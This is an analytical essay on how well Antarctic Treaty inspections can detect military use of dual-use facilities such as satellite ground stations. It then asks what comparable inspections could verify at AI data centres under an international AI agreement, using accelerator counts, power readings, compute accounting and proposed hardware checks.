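No Consultative Meeting has ever declared that a state broke Article I, the peaceful-use rule, and no inspecting government seems to have done so in a published report. The evidence about inspecting governments is indirect. The American and Australian reports of 2020 and 2023 recorded compliance with the rule at every site, and the critics who would gain most from a declared breach do not cite one. They argue instead that inspectors would have missed a breach.

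The lack of a formal finding is little evidence of compliance by itself, because the treaty gives no body the authority to make one. The inspection reports are better evidence. Each government writes its own report and needs nobody's consent, so if American inspectors had found a missile at a Soviet station in 1964, they could have reported it publicly. The United States would have had a strong motive to do so.

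The clean record also covers only Article I. Many governments have broken Article VII by not declaring their military personnel and equipment. The German Marshall Fund's *Polar Apposites* reports a more serious case, in which Russia blocked a Norwegian team from inspecting runways at Russia's Novolazarevskaya station in 2018. Hosts must keep all areas open to inspection, so a refusal would be a breach whatever was on the runways. The account is second-hand, and it is hard to reconcile with CSIS's 2024 view that all countries had been receptive to inspections.

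### What governments and critics have alleged

Recent accusations concern satellites and staff more than weapons. VOA (2024) reported that the Pentagon has said China probably intends its dual-use work in Antarctica partly to strengthen its armed forces. China Decoded noted that Alexander Gray gave no evidence for his claim that China kept undeclared soldiers at its bases.

Norway, an American ally, has faced a similar charge. According to GPS World, a satellite navigation magazine, the Norwegian author Bard Wormdal found that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had used the satellite station at Norway's Troll base. The agency supplies maps and imagery to the American armed forces.

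No state appears to have brought any of these accusations to the Consultative Meeting as a charge under Article I, and none is known to have opened a dispute over one. The United States came closest in January 2026, when it inspected Zhongshan amid suspicions about Chinese activity. It then submitted a report, which the other parties welcomed.

Outsiders cannot be sure what governments say to each other, because the meetings are closed and their records are discreet. Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomacy in plain English* (2025) criticized the 200-page report of the Milan meeting for referring to "some parties" and "many parties" without naming them. A government could have raised a suspicion at a meeting without readers of the records being able to trace it.

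But governments confront each other at these meetings, and the public hears about it. Jiji Press reported that in Hiroshima, Ukraine's delegation claimed Russia was detaining a Ukrainian scientist and demanded their release, and that Russia disputed the claim. Diplomats walked out of sessions in 2022 and 2023 when Russia replied to criticism of its invasion of Ukraine, according to a February 2024 commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. If a government had accused another of building a military base, the public would probably have heard about that too.

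### How much Antarctica is worth to armed forces

States may have obeyed the rule because breaking it would have gained them little. In October 1959, as the historian Beck recounts, The New York Times warned that the Soviet Union could use launching pads in Antarctica to "blackmail the entire Southern Hemisphere". No state built any, and within a few years both the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles that could reach their targets from home, so a launch pad at the end of a long, icy supply line would have been a waste of money.

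Antarctica is still a poor place for conventional forces. According to a Lowy Institute commentary on China's long-term ambitions, the continent's remoteness and extreme climate limit its military potential, at least with existing technology. Fears of Chinese control over the Drake Passage, the sea route between South America and Antarctica, are "overdrawn", according to another commentary on the institute's site. China's new Qinling station is on the other side of the continent from the passage.

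Critics reply that the military value now lies in space. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, lists rivalry with the United States among China's main reasons for being in Antarctica. That rivalry is strongest in space, where, according to OSW, Chinese research facilities play an important role. Satellites in polar orbits pass near the poles on every circuit, so a ground station there can exchange data with them far more often than one near the equator.

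Chinese military writing supports this concern to some extent. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defense University, describes the polar regions as an important direction for the country's expanding interests and as posing new tasks for the use of Chinese military power (quoted in GeoGarage's *Russia and China repeatedly rejected new marine protection areas in Antarctica*, 2024). The passage shows that Chinese strategists are thinking about Antarctica, but not what any station there is doing.

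The value of Antarctic ground stations may also be falling. According to the Lowy Institute's commentary on Chinese space technology, they matter less for the accuracy of BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, since China gained additional stations in Africa and South America. Satellites can increasingly pass data to each other by laser instead of sending it straight down. Starlink satellites serving McMurdo already use such links.

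Low military value therefore explains the absence of bases and manoeuvres well, but it explains the absence of military antennas and sensors less well. A government that already pays for a station, its fuel and its staff can add a receiver at little extra cost, so even a modest military benefit might justify it. Low value also makes it hard to credit inspections with the absence of bases, since states may not have wanted to build any.

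### Military activity that the rule permits

Some of what looks like a violation is legal, because Article I lets armed forces support peaceful work. The Mandarin's *Australia wants to install military technology in Antarctica* argues that the treaty regulates actions and does not specifically address technology, so states may also use dual-use equipment to support science. Global satellite navigation depends on ground stations, and modern Antarctic research depends on satellites. On this reading, inspectors who find military-grade equipment would still have to show that someone was using it for a non-peaceful purpose to establish a violation.

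The Strategy Bridge's *The Delineation of Militarisation in Antarctica* defines militarisation even more narrowly, as activity whose sole aim is to cause a military effect in war. It concludes that none has occurred in Antarctica. Those who argue otherwise point mainly to satellite ground stations, which have no clear or direct link to violence or destruction.

This test is narrower than the treaty. Article I bans "any measures of a military nature" and does not require that their purpose be solely military. Because the definition includes the word "sole", a ground station that helped guide missiles would not count as a violation if it also helped glaciologists. On CSIS's broader reading of the article, routine support for armed forces elsewhere might be a breach even if there were no military personnel in Antarctica.

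The parties have never agreed which reading is right. The clean record is unsurprising under the narrow test, which almost any station would pass. Under the broad test it would be a considerable achievement, but to confirm it, inspectors would have had to examine much more than they usually do.

The duty to declare military personnel leaves a similar gap. *Is Antarctica demilitarised?*, published in The Strategist by an Australian strategic policy institute, notes that private contractors now carry out research, engineering and intelligence analysis for armed forces. The article argues that the duty means very little if it covers only people in uniform. A state could then staff a military project entirely with contractors and have nobody to declare.

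China's policy of civil-military fusion makes it even harder to separate military from civilian research. According to the polar analyst Elizabeth Buchanan, quoted by GeoGarage, Chinese law requires all civilian research to have some military use, including research in Antarctica. Taken literally, this would give every Chinese instrument on the continent a military purpose. But because the requirement covers penguin counts as well as radars, it doesn't help an inspector decide which of them to worry about.

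### What short and infrequent visits can miss

Inspectors may also have missed violations. The Lowy Institute's *Eyes on the Prize* says that stations usually know a visit is coming, and that inspections are brief and involve few observers. It attributes all this to the difficulty of travel. Press and McGee, who defend the system, agree that most inspected facilities receive prior notice, which they say keeps inspectors safe.

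Inspections have also not covered every station. An article for the American Foreign Policy Council criticized them for being infrequent and missing some of China's stations. Inspectors have since visited Taishan and Zhongshan, but Kunlun was on the 2017 list of uninspected facilities, and the Australian and American inspections of 2020 to 2026 did not go there.

How much such visits reveal depends mainly on what a state might be hiding. Suppose a state is breaking Article I at a station, and each visit has a probability d of revealing the breach. If the visits are independent, n visits all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n, so at least one reveals it with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n.

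These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured d, the chance that a single visit reveals a violation. For an open military base with barracks and gun positions, d might be 0.9, and two visits would reveal it 99 per cent of the time. For a disguised use, such as a weather receiver that also supplies data to a navy, d might be only 0.05. Three visits would then reveal it with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

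Inspectors would need 45 visits to have a 90 per cent chance of exposing the disguised use. At one visit every ten years, roughly the rate for a typical station before the pandemic, that would take 450 years.

The same numbers show how far clean visits should reassure a suspicious government. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a station has a disguised military use, and three visits then find nothing. If the use exists, three clean visits in a row have a probability of 0.95³, or 0.857. If it does not exist, the probability is 1, assuming that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a new suspicion of

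(0.10 × 0.857) ÷ (0.10 × 0.857 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.087.

After three decades of inspections that found no violation, the government's suspicion has fallen only from 10 per cent to about 9.

| Illustrative case | Open base (d = 0.9) | Disguised use (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one visit reveals it | 90% | 5% |
| Chance that three visits reveal it | 99.9% | 14% |
| A 10% suspicion after one clean visit | 1.1% | 9.5% |
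| A 10% suspicion after three clean visits | 0.01% | 8.7% |

A clean report is thus strong evidence against an open base and almost no evidence against a disguised use.

Assuming that visits are independent probably overstates how much inspections detect. Inspectors from different countries follow the same checklist, and few of their teams have included electronics specialists, so a second team is likely to miss what the first missed. In the extreme case, where every team misses the same things, three visits reveal no more than one.

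Better visits would therefore help more than extra ones. If a radio engineer with two days on site could raise d from 0.05 to 0.3, one such visit would be about as likely to detect a violation as seven ordinary ones. Prior notice lowers d, mainly for disguised uses.

Violations can also be discovered without an inspection. Neighbouring stations exchange visits, and commercial satellites photograph the continent. In 2023 satellite images showed new support buildings and the groundwork for a larger structure on Inexpressible Island, three years after inspectors had left, according to Radio Canada International's *Satellite imagery reveals construction progress on new Chinese Antarctic base* (2023). A state that built a base at a station nobody inspects would still have to hide it from satellites. Satellite images help much less in detecting a disguised receiver.

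### Why looking at a satellite receiver does not settle its purpose

More visits alone would not solve the problem of dual-use equipment. The clearest example is a satellite navigation reference station, which is a receiver at a precisely surveyed position. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver calculates its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive. Since the receiver's true position is known, any discrepancy comes from an error in the satellite's clock or orbit data, or from a delay in the atmosphere. A control centre combines measurements from many such stations and sends corrections to the satellites.

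Every user of the system, whether a glaciologist, a container ship or a missile, then gets a more accurate position. Wu Xuefeng, who led China's project for a BeiDou facility in Antarctica, said it would improve the system's precision and make China more self-reliant in mapping the continent. Wormdal told an Australian newspaper group that the Chinese military wanted BeiDou for guiding missiles, and that a base in Antarctica made the system more reliable and precise. GPS World reported both statements, which can both be true of the same receiver.

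An inspector could photograph the antenna, check its coordinates and trace every cable without learning which account of its purpose mattered more. The military benefit occurs thousands of kilometres away, and the station's staff may not be hiding anything. Even complete knowledge of the equipment would not settle whether Article I forbids equipment in Antarctica that helps armed forces elsewhere.

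Few governments have an interest in asking whether satellite ground stations in Antarctica count as military. Russia has three there for GLONASS, its navigation system, according to GPS World, and Norway has a satellite station at Troll. CSIS lists GPS among the systems whose Antarctic infrastructure deserves study. The US armed forces run GPS, so an American complaint about receivers for BeiDou, China's system, would immediately raise the question of America's own.

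At the satellite ground station that China planned for Qinling, inspectors would lack facts as well as a rule. According to The Soufan Center, CSIS wrote in 2023 that the station's position might let China collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand, and data transmitted by rockets launched there. A dish that tracks a research satellite looks much like one that listens to a rocket. The two uses differ in the frequency, where the dish points at a given moment, and what data the staff keep.

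An inspector would need the antenna's schedule and recordings to establish those facts, and Article VII does not mention records. Staff could point the dish at a weather satellite throughout the visit. The American inspection of 2020 did not face this problem, because the ground station did not exist yet. Radio Canada International noted that the station would have inherent dual-use capabilities once built.

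Runways are ambiguous in the same way, on a larger scale. China plans a 4,000-metre blue-ice runway in Princess Elizabeth Land, with construction due to start in the 2026–27 season, according to UA.News' *Australia revives Antarctic logistics agreement with China*, which relays the South China Morning Post. Airliners could carry 30 passengers and 15 tonnes of cargo per flight. A runway of that size would presumably take military transports too, but Australia already lands air force C-17s at Wilkins, and Article I allows this. Inspectors can measure a runway, but its military value depends on how governments later decide to use it.

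Some writers are more confident in inspections. The article in The Mandarin, first published in The Conversation, argues that inspectors can determine whether states use modern technology in Antarctica for scientific or peaceful purposes. They can if the purpose is visible on site. An inspector could notice a radar with no research programme, or a locked room of equipment that the station's scientists cannot explain. But the inspector would see no such sign in a receiver that does exactly what its operator says while serving two customers at once.

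CSIS proposes a more modest approach that starts with an inventory. It recommends that the United States review what earlier inspections and declarations show about telescopes, telecommunications equipment and satellite infrastructure. If that information is insufficient, Washington could propose new entries for such equipment in the exchange system, which inspectors could then check on site. Governments would at least know how many receivers there are and could more easily notice a new, undeclared one, though the inventory would not reveal anyone's intentions.

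### Who could declare a breach

Even if inspectors found clear evidence of a violation, no institution could rule on it without the accused state's consent. No administrative body oversees how states implement the treaty, as NTI notes, and the Consultative Meeting decides by consensus. A state accused of militarising its station would take part in that meeting, and it or any allied state there could block a statement that it had broken the treaty.

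Consensus is slow even when no one is accused of a violation. In 2005 the parties adopted an annex to the Environmental Protocol on who pays for environmental emergencies. According to Daily Maverick, it had not entered into force 20 years later, and nine governments, including China and the United States, had yet to approve it. Agreement has also become harder to reach as the number of Consultative Parties has grown from 22 in 1989 to 29.

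Under Article XI of the Antarctic Treaty, states that disagree over the treaty's interpretation or application must first consult each other and try to settle the matter by negotiation, inquiry, mediation, arbitration or any other peaceful means they choose. If that fails, they may take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, but only if all of them consent in each case. If one refuses, they must all keep looking for a solution, with no deadline.

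The consent requirement had stopped two Antarctic cases before the treaty existed. In 1955 the United Kingdom asked the International Court of Justice to rule on its territorial disputes with Argentina and Chile. Neither country accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so in 1956 the Court removed the cases from its list without considering the claims. A government accused of a military violation would have at least as much reason to refuse consent.

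The Environmental Protocol is stricter here too. It makes dispute settlement compulsory for some of its rules, including the ban on mining and most duties in its annexes, so one party can take another to a tribunal without the other's agreement. A state could therefore face a binding ruling over its waste disposal, but not over placing missiles in Antarctica.

Governments have discussed small steps towards a stronger process. In the 2017 survey by the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States, Norway suggested a formal review of breaches. France thought the Consultative Meeting's unused power to appoint its own observers could help identify the right sites and motivate more countries to take part. But the meeting would still need consensus to act on the observers' reports.

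Inspectors also have practical reasons to be tactful. Secretary of State Rusk told the first American team to preserve friendly relations, and stations still depend on each other in emergencies. Australia and China have agreed to support each other's operations in 2026–27 with aviation, ground transport and emergency assistance, UA.News reports. They had a similar arrangement in 2019–20, when Australian inspectors visited China's sites at Taishan and Inexpressible Island. Australian officials reporting on a Chinese station would know that their own field parties might soon need China's help.

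Governments would be unlikely to stay silent about a plain violation out of tact, though. The United States would have gained a great deal from exposing a Soviet missile site during the Cold War, and it would gain from exposing a Chinese one now. Photographs of a weapon would have been hard to dispute. No government has published any, which is good evidence that inspectors have not found a weapon at any station they visited.

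Governments have less reason to make public accusations when the evidence is ambiguous. According to a Lowy Institute review of a book on Antarctica's military future, accusations of clandestine military use of scientific equipment would meet "corrosive counterclaims and demands for proof". A government that was suspicious of another country's antenna but had no proof could expect a public quarrel, harm to its scientific cooperation and no ruling. It would often be sensible to keep quiet or raise the matter privately. Outsiders can therefore learn little about dual-use equipment from the lack of public charges.

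### Whether mutual assurance is enough

Press and McGee argue that the system's purpose is mutual assurance rather than findings of guilt. A state that promises to keep its stations peaceful has to worry that others will cheat and gain an advantage. Declarations and inspections let it see that the others are keeping the core rules, which makes it easier for it to keep them too. On this view, the system works mainly through openness. It may be working well even if it never produces a formal finding, because each time inspectors find nothing alarming, governments have one less reason to arm themselves.

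The February 2024 commentary for the Lowy Institute similarly argues that inspections can show governments that the others are complying reasonably well. It also argues that managing conflict is part of the purpose of international law. It therefore treats walkouts and blocked proposals at the meetings as conflict that states are handling inside the system, rather than as the sign of decline that some see in them.

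History gives this argument some support. Seven claimant states and two Cold War rivals shared the continent for decades without fortifying it, although three of the claims overlapped. Regular access probably helped by making the worst rumours hard to believe. Once American inspectors had walked through Soviet stations, a magazine article about Soviet missile pads in Antarctica would have been easier to dismiss.

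Critics answer that the assurance is only as good as the inspections behind it. The Strategist's *The Antarctic Treaty System is on thin ice* warns that poor compliance may encourage militarisation "below the detection threshold". The illustrative calculation shows why that is plausible. Inspectors would almost certainly notice an open base and almost certainly miss a disguised receiver, so a government that knew this and intended to cheat would have reason to choose the kind of violation that inspections are least likely to detect.

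Press and McGee acknowledge that academics and think tanks have criticised inspections for being unable to detect dual-use technology or covert militarisation, and they cite a 2022 book that McGee wrote with two colleagues. They say their paper is not intended to debate the point, so they leave the strongest objection to their position unanswered.

The defenders also want changes, so the two sides are closer than this suggests. Press and McGee recommend fuller and faster reporting, modernised inspections and more access for journalists and civil society. The Lowy Institute commentary calls for more joint inspections, a regular planned programme of them and a review of what the checklists cover. A planned programme would end the decades-long gaps between inspections at stations such as Mirny, but it would also make visits easier to predict. Revising the checklists could help most with dual-use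 equipment, if governments added questions about antennas, which the lists now lack.

These changes would leave Article I as it is. The Lowy Institute's reviewer thinks rewriting it to cover dual-use equipment explicitly would be prudent only if relations between states were much better or a violation were egregious. Once governments reopened the text, some might press for looser rules, and the reviewer fears states could end up openly stationing military communications equipment in Antarctica to support operations elsewhere.

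## What inspectors could verify at an AI data centre

An AI data centre houses accelerators, the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. The same accelerators can work for a hospital and an army on the same day, so inspectors would face the problem they already have with satellite receivers in Antarctica. If a treaty copied Article VII and let states send inspectors into each other's AI data centres at any time, with access to every room, the inspectors could learn a good deal about the building and its equipment but very little about what the accelerators had been computing. Researchers have proposed ways to check the computing itself, but most of these are still designs or laboratory tests.

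### What inspectors could see

A visit could establish that a data centre exists and matches its declaration. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, say that a person there could perceive the building's layout, its hardware and the connections between machines without instruments. An inspector could compare these with the declared figures, much as inspectors in Antarctica can compare the number of soldiers at a station with the number declared.

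The most useful figure is the number of accelerators of each type. Servers often hold eight accelerators, each with its own identifier. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that states report the number and location of their accelerators, and that inspectors then look for a random sample of them. They think states could start immediately, because the method needs access to buildings but no new technology.

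The sample doesn't have to be large. Suppose a site declares 200,000 accelerators but also holds 10,000 undeclared ones, mixed in with the rest. One in 21 accelerators there is then missing from the list. If inspectors pick n accelerators at random and check each against the list, the chance of finding nothing wrong is (20/21)^n, by the same reasoning as for repeated visits to an Antarctic station. With 62 picks, that chance falls below 5 per cent.

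The calculation assumes that inspectors can choose any rack in any room. If the host kept one hall closed, inspectors would learn nothing about it from the sample, so they would need a right of access to all areas, like the one in Article VII. Surprise would matter less, because 10,000 accelerators, at eight to a server, fill 1,250 heavy servers, and a host would struggle to remove them within the 36 hours' notice that American inspectors gave in the Ross Sea region in 2020.

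Inspectors could also read the electricity meters and look at the cooling plant. Accelerators turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how much hardware it can run. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the power the declared chips should draw with the site's actual draw, to build confidence that the site has no undeclared chips. They warn that this is difficult where a site has accelerators of different ages or also runs ordinary servers.

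An inspector could trace the cables between accelerators to judge whether a site was equipped to train large models, though not whether it had done so. To train a large model, an operator splits the work among thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. Answering users' questions with a finished model requires much less traffic between groups of accelerators.

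Scher and Thiergart propose a rule based on this difference. Accelerators could have fast links within groups of, say, 128 and only slow links outside the group, leaving enough capacity for text but not for training traffic. They think operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code. Such a rule is well suited to inspections because, like the ban on fortifications, it concerns something physical.

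A ban on using particular accelerators at all would be even easier to check. Accelerators cannot compute without power, and inspectors could confirm that the power is off using meters, cameras or their own eyes. Scher and Thiergart remark that chips stacked on a table instead of mounted in racks are clearly not running.

Inspectors could count the staff, ask who employs them and notice any uniforms. But data centre staff mostly look after machines, and the people who decide what to compute usually work elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore learn less from meeting everyone in the building than they would at an Antarctic station, where the scientists live beside their instruments.

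### How many accelerators a power reading could miss

An accurate count of accelerators matters a great deal at a site like Colossus, a system built by the American company xAI. According to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, it was the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, with 200,000 accelerators and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. That is 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the other equipment.

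Suppose inspectors know this ratio, read the meter and divide. If their result is 5 per cent too low, they miss 10,000 accelerators. Colossus has a theoretical peak of 2 × 10^20 operations a second, or 10^15 for each accelerator. Two further figures are assumptions. One is that accelerators achieve 35 per cent of their peak in practice. The other is that training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, takes 2 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI has not published the real number. The missed accelerators would then perform

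10,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second,

and the training run would take

(2 × 10^25) ÷ (3.5 × 10^18) = 5.7 million seconds, or about 66 days.

The table repeats the calculation for other errors and for a run of 10^27 operations, which is 50 times as large.

| Error in the count | Accelerators missed | Time for 2 × 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 331 days | 45 years |
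| 5% | 10,000 | 66 days | 9 years |
| 15% | 30,000 | 22 days | 3 years |
| All of Colossus, for comparison | 200,000 | 3.3 days | 165 days |

An estimate of the number of accelerators based on power use would be good if it came within 5 per cent. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the main type in Colossus, at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Dividing 300 megawatts by that figure gives 231,000 accelerators instead of 200,000, a difference of 15 per cent. The 1.3-kilowatt figure comes from a server specification and probably leaves out cooling. Pilz and colleagues estimated power needs partly from hardware data, so their ratio of 1.5 kilowatts is also a rule of thumb. Inspectors with meters on individual racks could get a better estimate, but power use also varies with how hard the accelerators are working. Checking identifiers by hand is slower but much more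 reliable.

Whether an error matters depends on what the agreement bans. GPT-4 is far behind current models, and Pilz and colleagues report that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If an agreement restricted only runs of 10^27 operations or more, 10,000 missed accelerators would need nine years to complete one, and inspectors could tolerate the error. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the computing needed for a dangerous capability may fall as methods improve, so a safe margin of error could become dangerous within a few years.

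The last row of the table shows that the declared accelerators could complete a GPT-4-scale run in just over three days. Even if inspectors counted every accelerator correctly, they could easily miss the whole run between monthly visits.

### What a visit would leave open

Inspectors can find an old waste dump at an Antarctic station years later, but they could not tell by looking at an accelerator which computing job it ran last month. Harack and colleagues explain that computation is "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable hardware can carry out a given computation and that, without further information, nobody can tell which machine did it. Operators do keep logs, but Article VII does not mention a right to read records, and inspectors who could read the logs would still need a way to test them.

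Inspectors would face the same uncertainty about a data centre's users. Pilz and colleagues note that a supercomputer's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, since many are available remotely, for example through cloud services. A data centre in one country may train a model for a company in another, and its staff may not know what the customers are doing.

Inspectors would have even less chance of tracing copies of a model. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are stored in a computer file that an operator can copy. A state could let inspectors examine a model at one site while a copy ran at another. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one closely monitored data centre with strong security, which would have to be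 in place before anyone copied them.

Inspectors can recognise a banned military base because its purpose shapes its buildings. A state cannot station troops without housing them, and a gun position has little other use. The equipment, the people and the military effect are all in one place, or at least begin there. An accelerator, by contrast, looks the same, draws roughly the same power and needs the same cooling whether its user is forecasting the weather or planning an air campaign. A military model also has its effect elsewhere, in a headquarters or a weapon, just as the military benefit of a satellite navigation receiver is felt away from the receiver.

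Examining the model itself would only partly help inspectors determine its purpose. A model that estimates crop yields from satellite photographs could probably learn to count tanks with some further training, and a general-purpose model will answer a logistics question for either an aid agency or an army. Inspectors might notice soldiers on the staff or find the data centre inside a military compound, but they would still have to guess what the computing was for.

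An agreement that reserved data centres for peaceful purposes, as the Antarctic Treaty does for Antarctica, would therefore be very hard to check. Rules about quantities and capabilities are more promising. Inspectors can check a limit on the number of accelerators at a site, and if they have access to a model, they can test what it can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a rule requiring developers, before they deploy a new model widely, to test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain.

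They also point out a drawback of such rules. Even if inspectors could prove that a company had stayed under a limit on computing operations, someone would still have to show that the limit made anyone safer. States would be replacing the rule they care about with one they can check. The negotiators of 1959 did much the same when they banned all nuclear explosions instead of only non-peaceful ones.

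### What researchers would add to visits

Researchers have worked for several years on ways to check the computing itself. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early scheme with three parts. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory that an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could collect a large number unnoticed. Most later proposals contain some version of these ideas.

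Baker and colleagues divide the task into checking declared and undeclared uses of accelerators. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that the operator ran the work it described and that this work followed the rules. They also have to establish that there were no undeclared uses, at either known or hidden data centres. An Antarctic-style visit helps mainly with checking for undeclared uses, by confirming that chips have not gone missing from declared sites.

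Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for checking international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but none of the eight relies on visits alone. Seven include a register of where accelerators are, six include challenge inspections, in which a state demands to see a particular site, and five include tamper-proof cameras. Only three include re-running declared work. The agreement on inspectors carries less weight because some researchers worked on more than one of the proposals.

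Owners would register their accelerators with a central regulator, listing which ones they hold and where, and would update the entry at every sale. Scher and Thiergart think states could set up such a register within a year. New accelerators would be easier to register than existing ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could follow the chips from there to the data centre.

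Existing accelerators are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not necessarily reveal which building it is in. A register with gaps this large would give inspectors a poor baseline, and the Antarctic exchange system shows that governments do not reliably maintain even a simple register.

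Inspectors could test an operator's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps. The operator would save a copy of the weights at intervals and record the data, code and settings used in between. Inspectors would later choose a few intervals, load the saved copy from the start of each, repeat the recorded steps and compare the result with the next saved copy. A match would be good evidence that the recorded work led from one copy to the next. Repeating a few intervals takes far less computing than the original run.

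This works only if the inspectors and the operator both trust the computers that repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the states would build, maintain and guard together. At the time of the original work, the operator would hand over a short code computed from its data, known as a cryptographic commitment. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would not match if the operator later supplied different data to the neutral data centre. The inspecting state could then run its tests there and receive only the results.

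A match would confirm the operator's declaration, but inspectors would still have to rule out undeclared work. They would do this by adding up the time. Each accelerator can run for at most 24 hours a day, so if the operator can account for nearly all of those hours, too few are left for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The smaller the run inspectors want to rule out, the more complete the accounts must be, as the Colossus example shows. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations would take the whole system 3.3 days, or 0.9 per cent of a year, so xAI would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the available time to rule it out. A run of 10^27 operations would take 165 days, or 45 per cent of the year, so xAI would have to account for only somewhat more than half of the time. Both durations assume that the system always runs at 35 per cent of its peak. Accounting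 is thus far more practical for rules about very large runs than for rules about moderate ones. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to train one model across several sites, in which case inspectors would have to add up the unexplained time at all of a state's data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe devices that would record the data passing between accelerators, so inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Both states would have to examine the devices beforehand, since each would worry about what the other had built into them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checking in a way both sides could trust, though it offers a schematic design rather than a working product. Harack and colleagues think this kind of separate equipment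 could be ready sooner than new security features inside accelerators, perhaps after several months of concentrated work, but they acknowledge many open questions about cost and widespread installation.

Between visits, cameras on site could show whether anyone had added, removed or altered accelerators. Scher and Thiergart also suggest joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves through a data centre's gates, a method that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in the START nuclear arms treaty. Sensors could measure the power use of individual accelerators around the clock. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current drawn by one accelerator and could distinguish training from declared work almost every time, but a laboratory test on a single chip doesn't show that the method would work in a data centre.

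This would be much more intrusive than anything in Antarctica, where nobody watches a station between inspections. It would also solve the problem of the three-day run, which occasional visits cannot solve.

Inspectors could interview engineers, who know things that inspectors cannot see, such as which project used the accelerators last month. Baker and colleagues count interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence agencies' work as separate layers of checking, and consider them the quickest to set up because none depends on new technology. How well they work is uncertain and depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

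Harack and colleagues are more sceptical about using interviews in high-stakes agreements. A government determined to cheat could restrict inspectors' access to people who had seen a violation, or give sensitive work only to those it trusted. Harack and colleagues would therefore use interviews alongside other methods and would not let an agreement depend on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, can also interview declared nuclear staff, as one source of evidence among several.

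**Features inside accelerators.** An accelerator could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a result. Developers have already released a limited version of this feature. Baker and colleagues think such certificates would offer the clearest view of the computing, because every other method infers it from outside. But the inspecting state would have to trust a chip that the other state, or a company in it, may have designed or made. Such features also have a mixed security record, with Intel reporting 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions. Baker and colleagues warn that making accelerators secure enough might mean replacing millions of them.

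### What is ready and what is only proposed

Physical inspection is the most mature of these methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scale of assurance for audits of AI companies. The highest level combines short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect deception. The researchers who drew up the scale do not consider this level feasible yet.

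The table combines the available judgements. Scher and Thiergart's time estimates date from November 2024, and the time would presumably start only when serious work began.

| Method | What it would add | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying accelerators | Confirms declared hardware | Usable now |
| Register of accelerators | A declared total to check against | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
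| Interviews and whistleblowers | Leads about past and hidden work | Little preparation needed, effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
| Jointly monitored gates | Detects hardware entering or leaving | Under two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Sensors on accelerators | Detects types of work between visits | One to three years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Sampled re-running | Tests declared training runs | One to five years, with only medium feasibility (Scher and Thiergart) |
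| Network recorders | Compares traffic with declared work | Designs |
| Certificates from accelerators | Direct record of the computing | Limited versions, not yet secure enough (Baker and colleagues) |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons even then. Baker and colleagues, whose paper had not been formally peer reviewed, found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified. They add that the technical methods will probably remain open to circumvention until researchers have built them and tried hard to break them.

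Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. It can do so when inspectors need to count accelerators, check network limits or confirm that machines are switched off. It is less useful for verifying past computing, unless inspectors can also examine the operator's code and records, which requires far more access than a tour of the building.

Harack and colleagues would have inspectors check all the hardware at a site once, re-check small parts of it after maintenance or when another state asks, and make random checks that must be done in person. They think a reasonable number of inspectors could manage this, but say inspectors could not frequently examine every accelerator in the world in detail, because there are already millions.

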